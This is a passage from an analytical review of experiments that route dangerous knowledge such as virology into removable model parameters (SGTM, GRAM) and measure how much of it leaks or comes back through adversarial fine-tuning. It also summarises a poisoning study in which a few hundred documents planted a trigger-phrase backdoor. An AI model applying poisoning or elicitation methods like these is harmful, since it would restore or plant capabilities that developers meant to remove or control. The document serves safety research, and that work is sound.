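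Both versions ended training with a lower loss on general and neighbouring subjects than full SGTM. Biology articles also contain ordinary English and facts about places and people, and in these versions more of the network could learn from these articles. But at any given loss on the retain data, both had more biology knowledge after ablation than full SGTM or either filtered model.

This is the clearest sign in the Wikipedia experiments that labelled text leaks through open parameters. The joint-projection version differs from full SGTM only in its masks, yet it did worse than the filtered models. Widening the network wouldn't reduce the share of open parameters, because the output projections make up five twelfths of a block's parameters at any width, as long as the MLP's hidden layer stays four times as wide as the residual stream. An experiment at one model size can't show whether less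 knowledge leaks through these projections as models grow.

The original form of gradient routing achieved a balance between biology and other subjects similar to the weak filter's, and so better than the joint-projection version's. This is surprising because it leaves the output projections and some whole layers open, so it would be expected to leak at least as much as the joint-projection version. It probably did better because it learned little of anything. By the end of training, its losses on both biology and other text were about where the weak filter's had been after 20% of the run, when a model has had little opportunity to learn biology by any route.

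The team also tried activation masking, which switches off the shared units while the model processes a biology article. Its balance was again similar to the weak filter's, and it lost less efficiency than the original method. Because both methods change the whole course of training, comparing them with SGTM shows which works better overall but can't isolate the leak through the projections.

Joint attention closely resembles *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), a method with a different purpose, which is to collect word-for-word memories in particular hidden units. It assigns each training sequence a set of units that are active only on the sequences assigned to them. In one test on children's stories, the same sequence was repeated every 40 steps. An ordinary model repeatedly learned and partly forgot it, while the assigned units were protected from this forgetting.

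This kind of forgetting may make open shared parameters less of a problem when the aim is to isolate a memorised passage, because training on other text keeps overwriting what they have learned of it. It helps less when the aim is to isolate a whole subject. Biology articles appear throughout training, and many contain the same facts, so an open output projection is repeatedly trained on them.

### Two models from one run

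Full masking produces a model that is poor at biology even before ablation. With the designated parameters in place, the compute penalty on biology was 85%, so ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 15% of the compute. The model would be of little use to a developer who wanted to offer a capable one to vetted laboratories. The designated parameters are few, and they rely on embeddings that labelled biology articles can't adjust, which must especially hurt performance on technical terms that seldom occur elsewhere.

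Shilov and colleagues therefore tried looser settings. In the loosest, biology text could also update the embeddings and the down-projections W₂.

| Model | Designated hidden units per block | Biology penalty before ablation | Biology penalty after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, full masking | 64 | 85% | 99% |
| SGTM, down-projections and embeddings joint | 256 | 30% | 88% |
| Data filtering | none | 95% (nothing to ablate) | 95% (nothing to ablate) |

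Before ablation, the loosest version was almost as good as an ordinary model on everything except biology, with a penalty of 3% on the neighbouring subjects and a gain of 1% on general ones. After ablation, it knew as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, while the filtered model knew as much as one trained with 5%, so this version leaked. Shilov and colleagues describe its 88% penalty on biology as only modestly below filtering, but the equivalent compute is more than twice that of the filtered model.

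Comparing full masking with the loosest version can't isolate the leakage caused by the open parameters, because the versions with more open parameters also had more designated units. An intermediate version had 128 units and joint down-projections. The share of general articles labelled as retain data also rose, from 10% to 25% in the loosest version. W_O stayed masked in all three versions, unlike in the joint-projection version of the earlier comparison.

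These changes may have partly offset one another. Quadrupling the number of designated units gave them more capacity for biology, which should have improved the model before ablation and left less for the shared parameters to learn. More labelled retain data gave the shared layers more training without the designated parameters. If both changes helped to contain the biology, a model with only 64 designated units and the same matrices opened would have leaked more than the 12% suggests.

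## Removing Spanish from bilingual models of 8 to 64 million parameters

Nobody knows how much biology the classifier missed in the Wikipedia experiment, so that experiment can't show what fraction of the missed biology leaked. Shilov and colleagues measured the corresponding fraction in a simpler setting, where they knew every document's correct label and deliberately hid some of the labels. They trained small models of four sizes on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. Theirs appears to be the only direct measurement of how leakage from unlabelled text changes with model size.

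### Stories in two languages

The English half of the training text is TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories written by a language model. Shilov and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to translate every story into Spanish. The English stories come to 466 million tokens and the Spanish ones to 718 million, because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, was trained mainly on English and breaks Spanish words into more pieces.

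The team used SGTM, which masks the shared parameters in every block, and reserved one attention head and 64 hidden units per block for Spanish. Both languages shared the embeddings. A quarter of the English stories had the retain label, and the rest had no label. With perfect labelling, every Spanish story had the target label. The team then removed that label from a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories, and the model trained on those as unlabelled text.

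In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, routing removed Spanish more effectively than filtering whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled. The ablated model had a higher loss on Spanish than a filtered model trained on the same unlabelled stories. With 1% unlabelled, its Spanish loss was close to that of a model that had never seen any Spanish. However, it was worse at English than the filtered model, with a loss about equal to what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

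A wider test also varied how often the classifier mislabeled English as Spanish. Routing's advantage over filtering was clearest when the classifier identified between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. Filtering could match routing only when the classifier identified all of them.

### Converting a loss into an amount of Spanish

To find out how much Spanish had leaked, the team trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve ℓ(N), the loss on Spanish after an ordinary model has trained on N Spanish tokens. Now take a routed model that saw U unlabelled Spanish tokens and has a Spanish loss of ℓ_routed after ablation. The team looked up the amount N\* at which an ordinary model does equally well:

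ℓ(N\*) = ℓ_routed

leakage ratio = N\* / U

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the largest model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the two token counts is about 0.0067. Based on average story length, 965,000 tokens is about 2,800 of the roughly two million Spanish stories.

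The ratio is always 1 for data filtering because everything the filter misses leaks. A filter that missed the same 20% would have leaked about 150 times as much Spanish as the routed model.

Models learn fastest at the start, when a few thousand stories can teach the most common words and endings, so a small number of leaked tokens can account for a much larger share of the improvement in loss. In Shilov and colleagues' filtered models, Spanish loss dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few stories. A ratio of 0.0067 therefore doesn't mean that the ablated model has 0.67% of the Spanish knowledge in those stories.

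The team trained ordinary models at only some values of N and drew straight lines between their results. If the true curve drops steeply and then flattens, those lines lie above it, which makes N\* slightly too high. How much too high depends on how far apart the points are.

For the largest model, the ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. At every percentage, larger models had lower ratios. Shilov and colleagues give only this ordering, without figures, for the models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters. They conclude that routing becomes more effective as models grow, but describe their experiments as a proof of concept rather than direct evidence about models with billions of parameters.

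### Gradients as evidence of absorption

Shilov and colleagues explain the low ratios by absorption, and their evidence is the gradient test on unseen stories without masks. The model had trained with every Spanish story labelled. For each test story, they computed the relative gradient norm of each group of parameters,

r = |∇θ| / |θ|

where |∇θ| is the length of the gradient vector for the group and |θ| is the length of the vector of its parameters. Dividing by |θ| makes it easier to compare groups of different sizes.

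The designated parameters had a much higher r on Spanish than on English, as expected from absorption. On English stories, r was higher in the shared parameters than in the designated ones.

The separation between languages was much less clear in the shared parameters, which suggests that an unlabelled Spanish story changed them almost as much as an English one did. Yet the ablated model's Spanish loss hardly dropped when up to 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients explains the discrepancy. If so, Spanish stories may mostly adjust how shared units respond to signals from the designated units, and ablation removes those signals.

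Relative norms also don't account for the shared group's larger size. In the 64-million-parameter model, the designated heads and units have about 1.2 million weights, while the blocks have about 37 million shared weights. If typical weights in the two groups were equally large, an equal r would mean that the shared gradient was between five and six times as long as the designated one. The optimiser, AdamW, also scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a small but steady gradient can move a weight as far as a large one.

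The gradients are therefore good evidence that Spanish text updates the designated parameters, but weak evidence that it doesn't update the shared ones. The low leakage ratio is better evidence for that. The gradient test also used a fully trained model. Early in training, the designated parameters have few Spanish features to absorb unlabelled Spanish, so more of it may go into the shared parameters. Shilov and colleagues don't compare gradients across model sizes, so the test can't show whether absorption gets stronger as models grow.

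### What else changed with size

The four models differ in more than their number of parameters. Shilov and colleagues give the dimensions and training steps, and the two percentage columns are calculated from these.

| Parameters | Blocks | Width of residual stream | Hidden units designated for Spanish | Embeddings as share of all parameters | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 6 | 128 | 12.5% | 83% | 3,989 |
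| 18 million | 6 | 256 | 6.3% | 72% | 9,204 |
| 34 million | 8 | 384 | 4.2% | 57% | 17,484 |
| 64 million | 12 | 512 | 3.1% | 40% | 33,120 |

The team trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for minimizing loss with a given amount of compute. The largest model therefore had about 8.3 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about 8.3 times as many tokens. Either difference could have lowered the ratio.

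Longer training could lower the leakage ratio even if size made no difference. Suppose the designated parameters need 1,000 steps to specialise in a model of any size, and unlabelled Spanish leaks mainly before then. Those steps are a quarter of the smallest model's training but only 3% of the largest one's. Both models would leak the same amount of Spanish, but the larger one's ratio would be 8.3 times lower because its leak is divided by 8.3 times as much unlabelled text. The reported results don't rule this out. Training the smallest model on the full set of stories, or the largest on only the smallest one's share, would help to separate the effects of size and training length. Shilov and colleagues report neither experiment.

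The team designated 64 hidden units per block in every model, so the designated share of units fell as the models grew. But the designated weights grew almost 11-fold, from about 110,000 to 1.2 million, because the larger models had more blocks and more weights per unit. The Spanish of children's stories stayed equally simple, so the larger models had more room for the same subject, which may have helped absorption. A developer who used a larger model to learn a larger subject wouldn't necessarily get this benefit.

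The embeddings are another possible explanation. The embedding table has 50,257 rows at every model size, one for each vocabulary entry, so it holds most of the parameters in the small models. Labelled Spanish stories update this table, and ablation does not remove it. Any Spanish that leaks this way adds to N\*, but the ratio divides N\* by the unlabelled tokens only. When 20% of the Spanish is unlabelled, there are four labelled Spanish tokens for each unlabelled one.

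A small model that relied more on its embeddings could therefore have a higher ratio even if it absorbed unlabelled Spanish as well as a larger model. The leak through the embeddings seems minor in the largest model, which came close to perfect filtering when 99% of the Spanish was labelled. Training a model with perfect labels at each size, and scoring it on the same curve of ordinary models, would show whether the leak is also minor in the smaller ones.

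### The ratio and the absolute amount

The amount of knowledge left in an ablated model, rather than the fraction of stray text that leaked, determines what a user can get out of it. The equivalent amount of text, N\*, is the leaked fraction multiplied by U, the amount of stray text. If a classifier always misses the same percentage of the target text, U grows in proportion to the training data, so N\* will rise unless the leaked fraction falls at least as fast as the data grows.

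Shilov and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their training details allow an estimate. If the amount of Spanish was proportional to the number of training steps, the smallest model saw about 17 million unlabelled tokens at the 20% setting. The last column below gives the ratio at which each model would have leaked the equivalent of 965,000 tokens, as much as the largest model did.

| Parameters | Estimated unlabelled Spanish at the 20% setting | Ratio that gives a leak of 965,000 tokens |
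|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 17 million | 0.056 |
| 18 million | 40 million | 0.024 |
| 34 million | 76 million | 0.013 |
| 64 million | 144 million | 0.0067 (measured) |

For example, if the ratio in the smallest model were 0.1, that model would have leaked about 1.7 million tokens, and the largest model would have leaked 44% less. If the ratio were 0.03, the smallest model would have leaked about 520,000 tokens, and the largest almost twice as much. The ratio falls with size in both cases, as Shilov and colleagues report, so their result doesn't establish whether the amount of leaked Spanish also fell.

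There is some evidence that the absolute amount matters, rather than the share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included malicious documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest one's.

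Shilov and colleagues cite this result to argue that larger training sets need more accurate filters. The same reasoning applies to routing. If the number of leaked tokens determines the harm, a falling ratio is reassuring only if it falls faster than the amount of unlabelled target text grows.

The 420,000 poisoned tokens are not directly comparable to the 965,000 tokens' worth of leaked Spanish, because the poison taught a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. The same is true of another experiment, in which Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They tested only a narrow range of such behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more examples.

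Learning factual knowledge can also depend on its share of the training text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on short biographies mixed into web text. As the biographies' share fell, the number of steps needed to memorise a fixed set of them at first rose in inverse proportion, as expected if each biography needed a constant number of exposures. At lower shares it rose exponentially or faster, until memorising more than a trivial number of biographies became impractical.

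A few stray virology papers in an enormous training set might therefore teach a model almost nothing. This dilution helps only if the share of stray papers falls as the training set grows. If a classifier misses a constant percentage of virology papers, more papers get through but their share stays the same.

A model may also learn more from the same number of tokens when its training set is larger. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for knowledge of rare words, language models trained on 100 million words did better than models trained on 10 million, even on words that occurred equally often in both sets, apparently because the extra text helped them learn more from each rare word's context. If the same is true of leaked Spanish, 965,000 tokens represent more knowledge in the 64-million-parameter model than they would in the smallest one, and larger models would have better Spanish even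 if N\* were constant. Roland and colleagues give a similar caution about GRAM, since their larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

### A measurement without calibration

In their main comparisons, Shilov and colleagues calibrated the losses after ablation, as they did for Wikipedia, to correct for extremely low word probabilities. They skipped this step when measuring leakage, to reduce the number of settings and make model sizes easier to compare. Skipping it probably understates the leakage, because an inflated loss matches that of an ordinary model trained on less Spanish. Ablation can't have inflated the ordinary models' losses, since they lost no parameters.

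The effect on the trend is harder to predict. If ablation distorts the output of larger models more, part of the apparent fall in leakage is an artefact, but if it distorts smaller models more, the true fall is steeper than reported. The smallest model lost an eighth of its hidden units, which might mean that ablation distorts smaller models more, but only calibrated losses at each size could show whether it does.

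Without calibration, the first part of the ordinary models' curve is also hard to interpret. A model trained only on English learns to assign almost no probability to tokens found only in Spanish. Training on a few Spanish stories corrects this, and the loss can drop sharply before the model has learned much grammar. An ablated model that matches this part of the curve may have learned only which tokens are common in Spanish, or it may have learned some grammar but assign badly scaled probabilities. Eliciting Spanish through fine-tuning would help distinguish these cases, but Shilov and colleagues report fine-tuning tests only for their Wikipedia models.

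### Why Spanish is easy to separate

Many Spanish tokens rarely or never occur in the English stories, so a few words can be enough to identify the language. The designated parameters can then respond to almost all Spanish text and almost no English. The unlabelled Spanish stories were also chosen at random, which is the same easy case as in the experiment with tree stories. The newspaper story about the flu season is harder because most of it is ordinary news, and the sentence on how the virus attaches to a cell uses words that also occur in harmless biology.

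The translations also make the task easier. Every Spanish story has an English original in the full collection, so the shared parameters can learn its plot and everyday facts from English, and only the language needs to be separate. Virology is not so cleanly separated from the rest of biology. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, warns that some knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

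Roland and colleagues found an advantage for routing over filtering on more realistic subjects, in models of 800 million parameters with half of the labels missing. However, they list label errors that are non-random and depend on the data as a question for future work. Such errors could change both the amount of leakage and how it varies with model size. A larger model might recognise virology in an unusual document where a small one can't, and leakage would then fall faster with size than it did for Spanish. If virology shares most of its features with harmless biology in models of every size, leakage might hardly fall at all.

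## Removable modules for virology, cybersecurity and other fields, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published experiments with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) on models of up to 5 billion parameters, almost 80 times as many as the largest bilingual model. The target data include real research papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which overlap with general text far more than Spanish overlaps with English. In most experiments every text is labelled correctly, so any leakage comes mainly from labelled text that the team deliberately let update the shared parameters.

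### One large core and several small modules

GRAM replaces the MLP in each block with one large MLP and several small ones, called modules, with one module for each removable field. The layer adds up the outputs of the MLPs that are on:

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the vector that enters the layer, Eᵢ is one of the MLPs, and mᵢ is 1 if that MLP is on and 0 if it is off. The large MLP, E₁, is always on. It forms the core together with the attention layers, embeddings and normalisation layers, and the core is everything that remains after ablation. In the 800-million-parameter model, the large MLP has 6,400 hidden units per block and each module has 640.

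Batches of general text always update the core. In a set fraction of these batches, one randomly chosen module is also active and updated, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

During training on text from a removable field, the core and the field's module predict the text together. The module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only with a certain probability, which was 0.3 in an experiment on children's stories and 0.5 at 800 million parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version, in which this probability is zero and the core is frozen on such text.

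The team also sampled text from the removable fields at three or four times its share of the data. As a result, the core of the 800-million-parameter model learned from each virology paper about 1.5 times on average, compared with once for an ordinary model. This much exposure might be expected to leak nearly all of the removable knowledge into the core.

The virology module is on whenever the core learns from virology data, so the module may absorb much of what there is to learn. The core may also come to rely on the module's signals. In that case, removing the module would leave some of the knowledge latent in the core, and elicitation could bring it back.

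### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size, on all the text, and measure its loss on each field about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve to these measurements:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted for each field. Solving for s gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a loss ℓ:

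S(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

A model's compute ratio is S at its own loss, divided by S at the baseline's final loss. The baseline with 800 million parameters trained for about 23,600 steps, so an ablated model that predicts nuclear physics papers as well as this baseline did after 11,800 steps has a ratio of 0.5 on that field. A model that predicts a field better than the finished baseline has a ratio above 1.

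The compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues use for SGTM is based on the same idea, but it compares a model with ordinary models of several sizes that have all finished training. Roland and colleagues compare a model with a single baseline partway through its run, before the final stage, when the learning rate falls and the loss usually drops quickly. A finished model tends to match a fairly late point in the baseline's run, so GRAM's ratios are probably higher than they would be under the SGTM method.

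The sign of leakage is again the gap between the model and a filtered model of the same size. A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the field's knowledge has leaked, since a filtered model can reach 0.5 by learning from general text alone.

### Children's stories and a deliberate leak

The first experiment used two million short stories written by a language model, each with one of 48 topics. The removable topics were deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions, the first four in alphabetical order. The models had 26 million parameters.

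The team varied the probability that stories on these topics updated the core. In the table, the rows for 0 and 1 come from that test, and the other two rows come from the main experiment, which otherwise used the same settings. Each number is a compute ratio averaged over three runs.

| Model | General stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
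| GRAM, core never learns from removable topics | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, probability 0.3 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| GRAM, core always learns from them | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Data filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.870 |

At the chosen setting of 0.3, GRAM's ratio on removed topics was slightly lower than filtering's, both before and after elicitation. The differences were within the margin of error, so there was no leakage by the usual definition.

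In the top row, however, where the core never learned from the removable topics, its ratio on them was 0.09 lower than with filtering. A model can't contain less knowledge of a topic than one never trained on it, so the gap must have other causes. The ablated model had a narrower MLP than the filtered ones, with 1,856 hidden units instead of 2,048, and it did worse on stories in general. Most of the filtered models had also trained on one of the other three removable topics.

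Increasing the probability to 0.3 raised GRAM's ratio by about 0.08, to almost exactly filtering's ratio. Some of that rise came from better general storytelling, since the ratio on general stories also rose, by 0.04. The rest may well be leakage that cancels out the shortfall. A match with filtering therefore proves that nothing leaked only if the two models are equally good at general text.

When the core always learned from the removable topics, the ratio after elicitation reached 0.97, so the removal hardly withstood fine-tuning. Ablation alone still lowered the ratio to 0.89, which suggests that the modules took over part of the learning even without masks to force it.

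The topics differed in how much there was to remove. For stories of bygone eras, Roland and colleagues give a ratio of 0.899 for the filtered model, which had never trained on any of the four topics, and 0.903 for GRAM. The filtered model's ratio was high because the other 44 topics had taught it nearly everything it needed. For deadlines, the ratios were 0.637 for the filtered model and 0.612 for GRAM. Asked to continue a story about a boy woken before dawn by a whirring sound, GRAM with the module for alien encounters wrote about a small glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a robot.

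A second setting is the share of general batches trained with a random module on, which was half in the main experiment. The core can come to depend on modules if this share is too high. When every general batch had a module on, the core's ratio on general stories fell to 0.79 once the modules were off. The core scored 0.98 on its own when no general batch had a module on, but only 0.87 with a module added. Moderate shares avoided both problems, and higher shares slightly lowered the ratio on removed topics.

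The team also increased the number of removable topics from four to 20 while keeping their total share of the text at a fifth. The ratio on removed topics rose modestly and stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. This could be because more knowledge leaked, or because each topic had a smaller share of the text, so the baseline learned less that was specific to it. Telling these apart would require filtered models trained on the same mixtures. Twenty topics are also few compared with methods that make single Wikipedia articles removable.

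### Four fields at 800 million parameters

For a more realistic test, the team trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. The removable fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, stood in for a company's private code. Each field had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The team processed general and specialist papers the same way so that a model couldn't improve on virology just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

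The comparison included two other methods. The first uses LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small add-on matrices called adapters. The team trained a core on general text alone, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each field. With perfect labels, this method can't leak because the core is never trained on the removable fields. The second, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

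| Method | General text | Kept fields | Removed fields | Removed fields after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

GRAM's ratio on removed fields was 0.013 above filtering's before elicitation, which is within the margin of error, and 0.052 above it afterwards, which is not. The same fine-tuning helped the GRAM model more than the filtered one, as it would if the core still held some of the knowledge in latent form. This leak is small compared with that of MaxEnt, whose ratio nearly doubled with fine-tuning, but it is the clearest sign in the fully labelled experiments that letting the core learn from target text has a drawback. A measurement taken straight after ablation would mostly miss the leak.

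The ratios also differ widely between fields, which the averages don't show. When the team kept the virology module and removed the other three, GRAM's ratio was 0.070 on Lisp, 0.650 on nuclear physics and 0.760 on cybersecurity. The model evidently learns a great deal about computer security from web pages and general papers, but reading other programming languages helps it little with Lisp. For LoRA, which can't leak, the ratios were 0.103, 0.601 and 0.723, in the same order. GRAM's ratio was thus higher on nuclear physics and cybersecurity and lower on Lisp, and these differences partly cancel in the average. Only the difference on nuclear physics is clearly larger than the margin of error.

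Roland and colleagues also looked at the loss on individual words in a few sentences chosen as illustrations. Ablating the nuclear physics module raised the loss mainly on terms such as "fission" and "scission", as filtering did, and hardly at all on ordinary words, so ablation probably did not simply damage the model's English.

GRAM and LoRA differed more when several modules were on at once. With only the virology module on, the virology ratio was 0.985 for GRAM and 0.951 for LoRA. With all four modules on, it fell to 0.948 for GRAM and 0.780 for LoRA, even though GRAM had never trained with more than one module on. The differences seem to come from how the add-ons were trained rather than what kind they were. In models of 100 million parameters, the team built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and trained small MLPs the way LoRA adapters are trained, and the results depended on the training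 method.

### When half of the labels are missing

In one experiment, the team hid the labels of half the training text. The main paper presents this experiment alongside the 800-million-parameter results, but an appendix gives the size of its models as 400 million. On unlabelled text, GRAM turns on every module and updates all parameters. The team hoped that the right module would absorb most of what there is to learn. Filtering and LoRA treat unlabelled text as general text and train the core on it.

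| Method | General text | Removed fields | Removed fields after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Data filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| LoRA | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |

Immediately after ablation, GRAM had removed far more knowledge than either of the other methods. LoRA lost its protection because its core had now been trained on half of the papers before it was frozen.

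Elicitation removed nearly two thirds of GRAM's advantage, which fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Fine-tuning on half a million more tokens made no measurable difference to the filtered models, which had already trained on about ten million tokens from each field. GRAM's ratio rose by 0.16, so much of what it had learned from the unlabelled papers seems to have stayed in the core in a form that depended on the missing modules.

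In the series of model sizes discussed below, a 400-million-parameter model filtered with every label correct had a ratio of 0.500 on three of these four fields, and 0.661 after elicitation. If the fourth field makes little difference, the GRAM model with half of the labels missing was about 0.1 above this perfect filtering both before and after elicitation. The model whose filter missed half of the papers was 0.35 above it before elicitation and 0.19 after. By this rough estimate, GRAM leaked less than a third as much as the imperfect filter before elicitation and about half as much after.

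This is much more than one might expect from the leakage ratio of under 0.01 for Spanish, but that ratio is measured in equivalent tokens of target text, while the compute ratio is measured in steps of training on all the data. GRAM's core also learned from half of the batches of labelled papers, so some of the excess came from labelled papers rather than unlabelled ones.

The team had to change the design to get good results in this experiment. They shrank each module from 10% to 1.25% of the baseline's MLP, and the large MLP to 95%. They also hid the labels at random, so the unlabelled papers resembled the labelled ones. They ran the experiment at only one model size, so it doesn't show whether absorption of realistic scientific text improves as models grow.

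### Seven model sizes

To test the effect of size, Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general text and text from the four fields, with every label correct. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. Text from the removable fields always came to 1% of the general text. The reported results are for models that kept virology and had the other three fields removed. In their summary post, Roland and colleagues describe virology as the removed field, which doesn't match the paper.

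The next table gives ratios on the removed fields from Roland and colleagues' project page. The gaps are GRAM's ratio minus filtering's.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Gap | Gap after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| 100 million | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| 400 million | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.017 | 0.058 |
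| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| 2 billion | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

GRAM's ratio fell from 0.704 to 0.420, which Roland and colleagues describe as capability isolation improving with scale. But the ratio fell almost as far for the filtered models, which had no routed knowledge to leak. Most of the fall in GRAM's ratio must therefore come from something other than reduced leakage.

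Roland and colleagues speculate that more of a larger baseline's progress comes from learning the field itself and less from learning general English, so a filtered model falls further behind. They don't test this.

The evidence on leakage comes from the gap, which before elicitation shrank from 0.039 at 50 million parameters to 0.001 at 5 billion, though not steadily. After elicitation, the gap grew until 400 million parameters, had halved by 2 billion, and vanished at 5 billion. At 800 million parameters, it was more than ten times as large after elicitation as before. The core of the mid-sized models therefore still seems to have held latent knowledge that the measurement before elicitation did not detect.

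Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms, even as the gap in compute ratio shrinks, and that this is also true of filtered models. At 50 million parameters, the gap is 0.039 of the baseline's run, or about 38 million tokens of mixed text. At 2 billion parameters, it is 0.007 of the run, or about 285 million tokens. A model learns less from each token late in a long run, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable, but the calculation doesn't suggest that the absolute amount of leaked knowledge fell.

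### What fine-tuning brings back at each size

For every model size, the elicitation test used the same 512 passages per field, about 0.5 million tokens, and made up to 200 passes over them. The amount of text in each field grew with model size, so the elicitation text was proportionally smaller for larger models.

| Parameters | Training text per field | Elicitation text as a share of it | Filtering, before elicitation | Filtering, after elicitation |
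|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million tokens | 22% | 0.665 | 1.051 |
| 800 million | 40 million tokens | 1.3% | 0.491 | 0.579 |
| 5 billion | 249 million tokens | 0.2% | 0.419 | 0.449 |

At 50 million parameters, the passages made the filtered model better at the removed fields than the baseline, which had trained on those fields from the start. The filtered model was learning new material rather than recovering latent knowledge, and that much learning could easily hide a difference in what the two models knew beforehand. At 5 billion parameters, the same passages improved the filtered model only slightly.

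Roland and colleagues conclude that larger models resist adversarial fine-tuning better. This is true if the attacker has a fixed amount of text, which is a reasonable assumption for someone with a few hundred papers. An attacker who can collect more text for a larger model doesn't face this disadvantage. The team also expects that much more data or compute would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

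The gap between GRAM and filtering after elicitation is also hard to compare across sizes. Half a million tokens might be enough to reveal latent knowledge in a model of 400 million parameters but too few in one of 5 billion. Repeating the test with a fixed percentage of each field's text would help show whether the gap vanishes at the largest size because there was nothing to recover.

### Other reasons for the gap to shrink

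GRAM's general ability was further behind that of the filtered models at larger sizes. On general text, its ratio was 0.006 below filtering's at 50 million parameters and 0.020 to 0.031 below it from 400 million upwards. As in the story experiment, a weaker core also predicts the removed fields less well, so part of the narrowing gap may reflect a relative decline in general ability rather than less leakage.

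The LoRA models provide a partial check because they had no exposure to the removed fields. GRAM's lead over them on general text stayed between 0.009 and 0.020 at all sizes. The table gives GRAM's ratio minus LoRA's.

| Parameters | General text | Removed fields | Removed fields after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| 100 million | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.051 |
| 200 million | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
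| 400 million | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| 800 million | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| 2 billion | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| 5 billion | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

When LoRA is the reference, the gap before elicitation still shrinks with model size, but by a factor of about five instead of almost 40. After elicitation, the gap falls by only a third between 50 million and 2 billion parameters, then drops much more between 2 billion and 5 billion.

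The team also changed the training procedure in that step. Large models train on batches too big to process at once, so the computer processes each batch in pieces and adds up the gradients. In the GRAM runs below 5 billion parameters, this diluted the modules' updates with gradients from general text, and the team compensated by training the modules on target text three or four times as often. At 5 billion, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra target text. The virology module then performed far better than intended, with a ratio of 1.506, compared with 1.006 for the filtered model.

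A module that predicts its field so well should also absorb more, which would leave less for the core to learn. The other three modules trained under the same new procedure, so the tiny gaps at 5 billion parameters may be due as much to the better procedure as to the larger model. The team compared the two procedures at 200 million parameters, with a single run each, and the ratio on removed fields went from 0.70 to 0.69, which suggests a small effect. But that comparison doesn't include elicitation, where the drop at 5 billion is largest.

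The team also trained only one model of each kind at each of the two largest sizes. At 800 million parameters, where they trained three of each kind for the four-field experiment, the margins of error on removed fields were between 0.007 and 0.009. If single runs vary by similar amounts, gaps of 0.003, 0.007 and 0.001 can't be distinguished from one another or from zero. The evidence for the fall from 50 to 800 million parameters is therefore stronger than the evidence for any change beyond 800 million.

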